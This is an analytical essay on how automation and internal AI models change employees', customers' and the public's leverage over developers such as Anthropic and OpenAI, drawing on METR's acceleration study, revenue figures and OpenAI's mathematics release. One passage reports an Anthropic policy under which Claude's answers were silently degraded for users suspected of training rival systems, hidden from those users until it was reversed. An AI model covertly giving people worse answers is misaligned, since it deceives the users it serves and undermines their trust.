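The total also falls. With the square-root welfare function, the cost of keeping N people at a fixed level of welfare is proportional to Np/(N + p), which is five times as large for 500 people as for 20. If satisfying the original 500 costs $90 million, the figures are as follows.

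| Employees needed | Total spending | Public goods | Private goods | Private goods per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $90 million | $75 million | $15 million | $30,000 |
| 20 | $18 million | $3 million | $15 million | $750,000 |

Spending on public goods falls by 96 per cent. Total spending on private rewards happens to stay the same, but each remaining employee receives 25 times as much.

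The result depends on what the remaining employees want. If they gave public goods twice as much weight in their welfare, the share would be 44 per cent, and with five times the weight it would return to 83 per cent. A chief executive who chose the 20 for their interest in money would get a different result from one who kept the safety researchers. The example also assumes that each employee needs the same total welfare as before. Twenty people who are hard to replace could demand more welfare, which would raise spending on both kinds of goods without changing the shares.

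Automation might also make public goods cheaper. If AI did most of the safety testing and reduced p from 100 to 4, a leader who needed only 20 people would again spend 83 per cent on public goods. The leader may also still need many people outside the company. If there were 2,000 of them with the same tastes, the fall in staff would lower the share spent on public goods only from 96 to 95 per cent.

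The formula is least helpful when a benefit is shared only within the company. A better office or a more interesting research programme can satisfy every employee without helping anyone else. In that case, the 83 per cent figure is not evidence that the company served the wider public.

Automation reduces employees' leverage whether or not the company sells the model. A developer could release its best model to everyone and still use it to replace its own engineers. Keeping the model internal makes the replacement harder for outsiders to see and denies rivals the same tool.

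### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic gave METR data on computing power, training and unreleased models. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff members, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help.

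METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae calls this figure very uncertain. If the figure is right, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, instead of 1.9 times. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

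The estimate may be too high. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress on these may be faster than on research in general. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later figures look better by comparison.

Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so other researchers cannot check much of the work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify.

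Readers therefore have to rely unusually heavily on METR's judgement. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. It also reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but receives model access and free usage from the companies it works with.

Anthropic's own figures give a fuller picture of how its staff use AI, but they have had less outside checking. The company says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, which means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. On more than 90 per cent of the work, including that 26 per cent, Claude does at least large chunks under close human direction. Anthropic says Claude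 does not work fully autonomously on any of the research it measured.

Employees report much larger gains than METR measured. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into their answers, and a person who works faster does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

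The amount of code is a similarly limited measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day into its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR used this figure to estimate how much more research each person produces, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

The answer depends heavily on assumptions. Suppose a researcher once spent half her time writing code, and each result requires fixed amounts of code and other work. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, she could produce only twice as many results, and therefore twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code means that AI has also sped up her other work, that she now writes more code for each result, or both.

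These figures are good evidence that internal models speed up the development of later ones, at least at Anthropic. METR's estimate is the best evidence because it measures the models' progress, while the polls and the code count measure activity during development. The estimate does not show how many employees Anthropic could now do without.

### What outsiders could not use

The internal-public gap is the difference between a developer's best internal model and its best public one on the same day. In *If it's not safe for the public* (November 2026), Jacob Brinton calculated this gap for Anthropic from a chart in METR's report. He compared the company's public models with those most of its employees could use, for each day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about 5 points on Anthropic's index. The estimate ranges from 4.5 to 5.4 points depending on how the data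 are treated, and the higher figure accounts for a period when Anthropic had rolled back Fable, one of its public models.

How much time this gap represents depends on the pace of progress. If the index rose by 15 points a year, a gap of 5 points would equal four months of progress, and at 30 points a year it would equal two. These rates are illustrative, but they show that a developer progressing faster can release each model sooner and still be the same number of points ahead of its public models.

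Brinton's average covers seven months at one company and does not show whether the gap widened during that time. The gap is measured only from when most employees had access. Smaller teams may have used some models earlier, in which case the gap between those teams and the public was larger.

The gap also affected what outsiders could infer about the pace of research. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. The technical documentation for Haiku 5.5, a public model, had given the acceleration as 1.7 times. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer internal models. Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had jumped once with Mythos, with no lasting change.

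This is direct evidence that outsiders can miss part of an acceleration. It is weaker evidence of undetected power, because Anthropic invited METR in and let it publish the main result, and a developer that wanted to hide its progress would presumably have done neither.

Even if AI companies released the same models they use internally, they would still have far more computing power to run them than outsiders do. Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, estimates that the companies devote something like 10,000 times as much computing power to their own use of AI as ordinary users have. The number is a loose guess, but a company can clearly run many more copies of a model for much longer than a subscriber can. A later section discusses Brinton's proposal to let companies use only publicly released models for their own research, which would close the gap in capability but not the gap in computing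 power.

### Rivals, missing autonomy and employees

Competition limits what one company can do with an internal model. A September report from Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, and that the gap had narrowed, according to *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* in Tom's Hardware. If the comparison used public models, the best internal ones were probably further ahead. Even so, a developer whose rivals are several months behind has little time to turn its lead into lasting power, unless its research speeds up much more than theirs.

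No one has yet shown that AI research can sustain its own acceleration. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. People at Anthropic still choose and supervise the research. Even if AI doubled the pace of research, the pace could then level off or keep rising. If the first internal model raises the pace from 1 to 1.5 and each later model adds half as much as the one before, the pace approaches 2 but never exceeds it. If each model instead raises the pace by 50%, the pace passes 5 after four models and keeps growing.

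METR saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident of this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Forecasters have also underestimated the effect so far. Zvi notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that the company's research will be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. His date assumes that AI will take over the remaining tasks as quickly as it did the earlier ones, although the hardest tasks may well be left until last.

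Until then, leaders need their researchers. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists them, and assistance can increase their leverage. When a researcher produces twice as much with AI, the company loses twice as much work if she resigns. Her leverage disappears only when the model can do the job without her. The number of employees a leader needs might therefore change little for years and then fall quickly.

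Employees can also tell the public what is happening inside the company. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he then wrote in The Atlantic about a "broken" culture and a lack of care as the company moved from one launch to the next. One resignation may inform outsiders without changing what the company does, unlike the staff's joint threat to leave OpenAI in 2023.

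Such collective pressure works only while the company needs the employees who apply it. Employees who expect a model to replace them have a reason to ask for binding limits on its use before it can do their jobs, because afterwards threatening to leave would give them little leverage.

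## What leverage customers have and when it weakens

Employees may lose their leverage as models take over their work, but a company that sells its models still needs people to pay for them. Customers are outside the selectorate, so they resemble taxpayers who can't vote. A government may still look after those taxpayers' interests because it needs their money. The comparison is imperfect because a government can punish people for not paying, while a subscriber can cancel at any time.

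### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation starts to serve them badly. Exit means leaving, which for a customer means buying elsewhere. Voice means staying and trying to change things by complaining, petitioning or protesting. Customers can exit without coordinating, but managers learn little from falling sales about what went wrong. Voice lets customers make a specific demand, but it takes effort, and one person's complaint is easy to ignore.

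Exit depends on having a rival product and being able to switch easily. A programmer whose software offers several companies' models can switch in seconds, while a bank that has tested its procedures on one model and connected it to its records may need months. Voice is stronger when users are organised, although a very large buyer can take a complaint directly to the company. The threat of exit also strengthens voice, because managers listen more carefully to a customer who could leave.

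When customers leave (exit), they can also weaken the pressure from complaints (voice). Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which kept serving its customers badly even though lorries competed for its freight. The customers who cared most about reliable delivery switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people most likely to complain. Losing their money had little effect on the railway because the state covered its deficits. An AI company could be in a similar position if its investors were willing to cover its losses for long enough.

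Customers also put little pressure on a company by leaving over a fault that its rivals share. Hirschman pointed out that each firm may then lose unhappy customers but gain those of its rivals, so that no firm's sales fall. If every developer kept its best model for internal use, a customer who objected could not avoid the practice by switching.

### Protests by AI users

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed its older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without warning. Many users wanted GPT-4o back because they had built their work around it, liked its warmer style or had become attached to it. Within about a day, Sam Altman announced that paying subscribers could choose it again, and he later promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

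The concession lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, with two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. That was probably hundreds of thousands of people, and they protested again, but OpenAI went ahead. The first protest involved many paying customers at once, and their request was easy to grant because OpenAI still had the model. By the second, most users had stopped using GPT-4o, and those who remained could withhold much less revenue.

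Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade Claude's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system. In 2026, researchers objected to the company changing the model's behaviour without telling users, and Anthropic reversed the policy. The researchers probably accounted for little of Anthropic's revenue, but they could explain the problem publicly and were respected in a field from which the company recruits.

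Users could protest only because they had found out about the policy. Someone who gets a worse answer cannot easily tell whether the company degraded it or the model made a mistake. For the same reason, outsiders would find it hard to verify that the reversal has lasted. Konwinski objects less to the decision itself than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make it, and the reversal did not change that entitlement.

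The clearest attempt to organise a customer exit was QuitGPT, which began in early February 2026 and urged people to cancel ChatGPT. The campaign was initially about a political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It grew after OpenAI agreed on 27 February to supply models for the US Defense Department's classified networks, just as the government was cutting ties with Anthropic. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent from one day to the next. Anthropic's Claude, an obvious alternative, became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

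Within days Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI kept the contract but added wording against using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Some OpenAI employees had also objected, so the boycott may not have been the only reason for the new wording.

The uninstall figure compares two days and does not show how many people left for good. Any lasting loss was small compared with ChatGPT's growth. OpenAI reported about 900 million weekly users in February. In November it told investors that about 100 million people, or 8.5 per cent of weekly users, were paying for ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). This implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users.

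In all three cases, the company soon made a concession but kept the power to decide what to do next.

### Facebook's user votes

Facebook once gave its users a formal vote. In February 2009 it changed its terms of service in a way that seemed to give it permanent rights over what people posted. Users protested, and the company restored the old terms within days. It then promised a vote on any future change that drew enough comments, but the result would be binding only if at least 30 per cent of active users took part.

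In late 2012 Facebook proposed to end its user voting system and to share data with companies it owned, such as Instagram. About 669,000 people voted in December, and 88 per cent of them opposed the changes. Turnout was 0.07 per cent of Facebook's roughly one billion users, and about 300 million votes were needed for the result to be binding. The company treated the result as advisory and abolished the votes.

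Many users may not have known about the vote or may have thought it pointless, so the low turnout does not show that they were content. Even a binding vote would have covered only policies, not who led the company. The informal protest of 2009 involved far fewer than 30 per cent of users but achieved more than the 2012 ballot. A small protest can succeed if the company fears it will grow, but a very high turnout threshold lets the company count everyone who did not vote in its favour.

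### Whose money the developers need

Customers' leverage depends on how much of a developer's spending they pay for, and Anthropic and OpenAI differ widely on this. The table gives their results for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's figures come from its amended prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. OpenAI's come from an investor presentation that unnamed sources described to reporters, according to PYMNTS and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*.

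| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | About $10.9 billion |
| Share of operating costs covered by revenue | 97% | 48% |
| Status of the figures | Published in a regulatory filing, quarterly and so probably unaudited | Unpublished and unaudited |

The percentages in the last row are calculated from the two rows above. They allow only a rough comparison because the companies have counted revenue differently in the past. Unofficial figures can also be badly wrong. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion, after earlier reports had suggested about $70 billion.

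Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for how much they use its models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Subscriptions such as Claude Pro and Max bring in a smaller part. A business that pays by use can easily move part of its work to another model without cancelling anything.

A few of these businesses have considerable leverage. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its $33.24 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each. That is about as much as 9 million people paying $20 a month would provide over the same period. Business Today reports that just two customers provided nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025, and that many large clients had no long-term contract. If a customer this large wanted a change to Claude, Anthropic would have a strong reason to discuss it, whereas millions of subscribers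 would first have to agree on what they wanted to have similar leverage.

OpenAI depends more on individuals, but it has not published a full breakdown. If each of its 100 million paying customers spent $20 a month, they would bring in $6 billion a quarter, or 60 per cent of revenue. The real share could be very different, since some plans cost much less and others much more. The other 91.5 per cent of weekly users pay nothing. OpenAI has a reason to keep them because of advertising, but it loses almost nothing when one of them leaves.

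So far, most of Anthropic's customers have been spending more. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that customers who had spent $100 one year earlier were spending about $900 on average, even counting those who had cut back or left. Switching may be getting harder. Financial Express reports that over half of the customers worth at least $100,000 a year used both Anthropic's developer platform and one of its applications in the third quarter, up from about 30 per cent in late 2025. A company that uses several connected products has more to replace if it leaves.

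Competition still affects sales. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140 per cent to about 47 per cent, while OpenAI gained ground with new models and aggressive price cuts. Anthropic also returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Zvi attributes the slowdown partly to disappointing Claude models and a strong rival from OpenAI, though he also mentions claims of a seasonal dip. Anthropic warned investors that customers could spend less or move to cheaper or open-source models (The Tribune, *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*).

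This is better evidence of leverage than the protests, because it involves far more money and a lasting choice between products. But this leverage mainly gives a developer reasons to offer good models at low prices. A business that switches to save money puts no pressure on the developer to test its internal models more carefully or to share control.

### States that don't need their taxpayers

Some governments have needed their people less because they had another source of income. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses this history to argue that AI could make states less responsive to their citizens.

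Most states depend on their people for taxes, labour and soldiers, so even apart from elections they have reasons to educate people, protect their health and keep their cooperation. A rentier state lives largely on income from outside the domestic economy, usually from selling oil. It can leave its citizens largely untaxed, and untaxed citizens tend to take less part in politics. It can also use the income to keep elites and the army loyal. This resembles the small-coalition case in selectorate theory, except that it depends on where the money comes from.

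Kulveit and colleagues expect AI profits to have a similar effect. If AI systems did most of the work, they would also generate most of the taxable income. A government could then neglect its people's education and health without losing much revenue, and it would have less to lose by taking away their rights. Citizens might keep the vote but lose much of the influence they had because the government needed them.

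*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) repeats the argument and proposes that governments tax the use of AI models before they lose their incentive to do so. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have used oil money to pay for public services and government jobs. Their citizens have little political influence, so these two countries suggest that a state that does not need its taxpayers may still treat them generously, but will decide for itself what to give them.

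The history is disputed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. Established institutions can evidently protect people even when a government no longer needs their taxes.

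This objection is less reassuring when the argument is extended to AI companies, which goes beyond what Kulveit and colleagues claim. Norwegians already had the vote when the oil money arrived, whereas customers have no such vote over a developer and would have little formal protection if it stopped needing their money.

A developer could fund itself without selling to the public in several ways. Investors might pay for research in the hope of much larger profits later. The company might use an internal model to design drugs or trade securities and sell only the results. A government might buy enough to replace the public as a customer. In each case the developer would still depend on others for money, but on far fewer people.

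Customers could also lose leverage because they have less to spend. Kulveit and colleagues note that people can steer the economy by boycotting companies or buying products that fit their values, but that most people get their money from work. If AI replaced much of that work, households would have less income, and their boycotts would put less pressure on companies. A developer that sold mostly to automated businesses could then ignore a consumer boycott even if it still depended heavily on revenue.

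### Why a leading developer might stop releasing its best models

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects developers to need their public products less as AI speeds up research. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) predicts that releasing the best model will come to have greater downsides and smaller benefits for the leading company. He wants a rule, discussed in a later section, requiring developers to release models before using them to build better ones.

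Before releasing a model, a company has to build filters against misuse, design the product, arrange secure hosting with cloud providers, and deal with legal and public-relations questions. It also has to train the model in skills that customers want but its researchers do not need, such as making slides or animated videos. This work is one reason that a company trying to build the next model as fast as possible loses some of its lead with each release.

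Patel also expects public releases to cause political problems. He thinks AI is probably a year or two from automating some white-collar jobs completely, though he says the data do not show this yet. Each new release might then threaten another group of workers and make governments more likely to intervene. A company that used the same model only for its own research would attract less attention.

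Current sales would also matter less. Patel argues that a company would earn far more in the long run by being first to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than by selling somewhat more of its present models. Anthropic's prospectus gives this some support. As Zvi reads it, the company has made recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

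A small calculation helps to separate the parts of Patel's argument. It adapts a condition from Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, which models when an AI would still gain by cooperating with people. Suppose customers use a share x of a developer's computing power, and their payments let it afford all of it. Preparing models for release costs a further share c that could have gone into research. Without customers the developer could afford only a share θ of the computing power, but could use all of that for research. It does more research by selling its models as long as

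1 − x − c > θ

If customers use 40 per cent of a developer's computing power and releasing products uses another 10 per cent, 50 per cent is left for research. If investors would pay for only 30 per cent of that computing power without sales, the developer should keep selling. If they would pay for 70 per cent, it could do more research by withdrawing its products.

Faster research makes the computing power on both sides of the inequality more productive, so it does not change the answer by itself. It changes the answer if it makes investors more willing to pay, which raises θ, or if more frequent models create more release work, which raises c. Patel's argument therefore depends heavily on investors, who would have to keep paying for years based on research they might not be able to see, with few or no sales to reassure them.

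### What the developers still have to pay

Anthropic has committed to spend far more money than it has. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026, and its listing and a private sale of shares raised at least $107.3 billion more, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The total of about $239 billion is more than three times the roughly $70 billion due in the following year, but only about 27 per cent of its total commitments. The rest must come from customers, lenders or further investors.

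Daily Sabah reports that many of the agreements allow no cancellation, so much of this spending is hard to reduce if sales fall. A developer that withdrew its products could use the computing capacity for research, as Patel fears, but it would still have to pay for that capacity.

Customers have also paid for much of Anthropic's growth. Zvi reports that by the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $131.7 billion, so it had used less than $10 billion of outside money. Its revenue since the start of 2023 was about $21 billion. OpenAI's investors are covering more than half of its operating costs, which shows that investment can replace customer revenue on a large scale. But those investors are funding a company whose revenue grew by nearly 50 per cent in a quarter, and they might be less generous to one with no revenue.

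Anthropic's investors are also betting on the future. Its valuation at the listing was roughly 43 times its revenue over the previous year, which supports Patel's claim that present sales are a small part of what the company hopes to earn. But investors have few ways besides current sales to judge whether those hopes are reasonable, so losing many customers would probably also make it harder for the company to raise money.

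A developer with a clear lead can sell a weaker model than the one it uses internally, which is easier than withdrawing from the market completely. Suppose its internal model scores 130 on some index and the best rival product scores 100. The developer could release a model that scores 105 and keep most of its customers, while using the better one for research. If the rival then released a model that scored 125, the developer would have to release something better or lose sales. Customers who can leave only force a company to match what they could get elsewhere, so as its lead grows, they have less influence over whether it releases its best model, even while it depends on their money.

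Patel's prediction is therefore more plausible for the newest models than for AI products in general. A leading developer loses few sales by withholding its best model if its older ones still beat the competition. If it withdrew all its models, it would need more funding than investors have yet offered a developer without customers.

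## Whether benefits spread with the number of users

The number of users is a poor guide to how widely a model's benefits spread, and the kind of benefit matters more. A developer that keeps its best model to itself can still give away what the model produces. Another may sell its model to a hundred million people who each get something that helps only them.

### Private goods, club goods and public goods

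Economists classify goods by whether the supplier can exclude people who do not pay and whether one person's use leaves less for others. Both are true of a private good. When a model drafts a subscriber's job application, for example, it uses computing power that could have served someone else, and the better application helps only her. Neither is true of a public good, such as a published proof, which anyone can read without using it up. A club good is open only to paying members, but one member's use does not leave less for the others. If a company sold access to a database of proofs, any number of subscribers could read the same one.

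A subscription is a private good in the economists' sense but not in selectorate theory, because subscribers are outside the winning coalition.

One discovery can produce several kinds of economic good. If an AI model finds a cure and its developer publishes the recipe, anyone can learn from it. But for about 20 years, a patent may let its owner charge others to use the recipe, and each pill is a private good.

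| Kind of good | From a model used only internally | From a model sold to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Faster research and higher profits for the developer | A subscriber's finished work, a firm's lower costs |
| Club | Results that the developer sells to subscribers | Features that only paying customers get |
| Public | Proofs and software patches that the developer publishes | Free software and research that customers publish |

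Models that are not released to the public can still produce public goods. OpenAI has published proofs from an internal model, and repairs to security flaws found with the restricted model Mythos can protect people who have never used it. Most of what a developer sells to the public, meanwhile, is private goods.

Developers can charge for private and club goods, so they have a lasting commercial reason to supply them. Published proofs bring in no revenue directly. A company may publish them for the publicity or because its leaders think they should, but it loses few customers if it stops publishing.

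### Who gains from products sold to the public

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, studied about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and they used software to classify the messages so that no person had to read them. By June 2025, 73 per cent of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. Nearly 80 per cent of conversations were about practical advice, information or writing. These uses mostly benefit the user, although a teacher who plans a better lesson also helps her class.

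Use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, from a lower starting point. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age people and found large differences. Singapore's share of use was about 4.6 times its share of working-age people, and India's was about 0.27 times. Across countries, 1 per cent more income per person went with about 0.7 per cent more use per person. On this pattern, a country with ten times another's income per person would use Claude about five times as much per person (10 to the power 0.7), so use was unequal, but less so than income.

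Counts of conversations do not measure how much people value them. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025) estimated the consumer surplus of generative AI, its value to users beyond what they pay. They asked Americans how much money they would need to give up generative AI for a month. The average was about $98, or roughly $97 billion a year for 82 million users. The main providers earned about $7 billion from these products in the United States in 2024, so users appear to have kept most of the value.

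The total may overstate what users gain as a group, because some of them may use AI mainly to keep up with others. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) found a similar effect with TikTok. Students wanted about $59 to leave the app for four weeks while others stayed, but would have paid about $28 for everyone at their university to leave, themselves included. If job applicants use AI because their rivals do, each would want a lot of money to give it up alone, even if they would all be as well off if everyone gave it up.

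Firms adopted AI more slowly than individuals did. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use it. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) reported a rise from 3.7 per cent of firms in September 2023 to 5.4 per cent in February 2024. Rates ranged from 1.4 per cent in construction and agriculture to 18.1 per cent in the information sector. The overall rate passed 9 per cent in 2025. The bureau then widened its question from AI use in producing goods and services to use in any business function, which partly explains why later figures are higher.

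Falling prices help poorer users most. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. It fell from $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a 286-fold drop. Customers got these lower prices without any vote in the companies, largely because developers competed and found cheaper ways to run models.

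The price of the best models has not fallen as far. GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens when OpenAI launched it in March 2023. According to the technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, the top public models from OpenAI and Anthropic each cost $40. Newer models also tend to write many more tokens before they answer, so a single difficult task may cost more than it did in 2023. People who can pay very little can therefore use older capabilities almost for free, but not the newest ones.

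### Delay, computing power and wages

Outsiders also have to wait for new capabilities. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that an internal model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The model was still not public nearly 12 weeks later, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). These delays may get longer. Parekh relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer think their companies can safely release their most capable models.

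A delay of a few months in a model's public release hardly matters to someone who wants help with an email, but it matters much more to a company that competes with the developer's products, or to a patient whose treatment depends on research that uses the model.

Computing power is another limit. Parekh describes a research run at Anthropic that produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. He compares it with the maximum use of a $200-a-month plan, which the research firm SemiAnalysis values at about $2,500 at list prices. That buys roughly 60 million tokens a month, or 3 million in 36 hours, about a tenth of what the research run used. He estimates that the run used about fifty times as much as a typical subscriber.

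The comparison spreads the customer's allowance evenly over the month. If she could use it all at once, it would cover nearly two such runs, though not on the unreleased model that Anthropic used. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing and get far less than she does.

When workers use chatbots, their employers may keep much of the gain. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time on average. The study found no effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and it could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

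Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that workers received only 3 to 7 per cent of the productivity gain as higher pay. On a salary of $50,000, saving 3 per cent of working time is worth $1,500, of which the worker would get between $45 and $105. The rest might go to the employer, to customers through lower prices, or to the worker as an easier day. Their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots were much weaker, so the gains are probably larger now. Workers do not get a larger share of the gains just because models improve, since the employer usually decides how to use the time saved.

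### The mathematics that OpenAI gave away

OpenAI's mathematics release is the clearest case of a public good from a model the public cannot use. The company started training the model on 28 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and within four weeks claimed that it had solved more than 100 open problems. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

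Anyone can read the manuscripts, and their open-source licence permits reuse. One claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is connected to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. If true, the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, would lower that bound to 1/2.

Another result concerns the multiplication of two square tables of numbers with n rows each. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports a method whose number of steps grows roughly as n to the power 2.25, compared with about 2.37 for the best method known in 2024. Nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. Even if everyone could use a practical version, it would save the most money for companies that run AI models on a large scale, including OpenAI, because most of the models' computation consists of such multiplications.

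Researchers outside OpenAI, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed that a proof the company had published also solved a harder problem about the limits of computer circuits, according to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, a Ukrainian summary of a New Scientist report. OpenAI had not asked its model to solve that problem. The researchers did not need access to the model because they had the proof.

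#### Who chose the problems

After their models had mastered easier tests, OpenAI's staff compiled sets of unsolved problems, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. They gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results they considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Some of the questions were so specific that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had come up with them and suggested the model had. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this, according to Infobae.

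Commercial rivalry also influenced the choice. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it set the model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Each of the seven problems carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing power for the effort.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, surveyed mathematicians and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. OpenAI consulted the group about how to publish but did not accept this request. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* argues that such tests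 help the company develop tools for scientists, and says the company is working to release the model.

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It also denied that the release advances mathematics. That denial seems too strong if many of the proofs are correct and other people can build on them. Its complaint about control is more convincing, because mathematicians had no vote on which problems the model attempted or whether it should attempt them.

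#### What outsiders could check

About 42 per cent of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People have to check the rest, and some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Within two days OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because experts had found a significant error, and it later corrected others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some serious mistakes among those without a Lean version.

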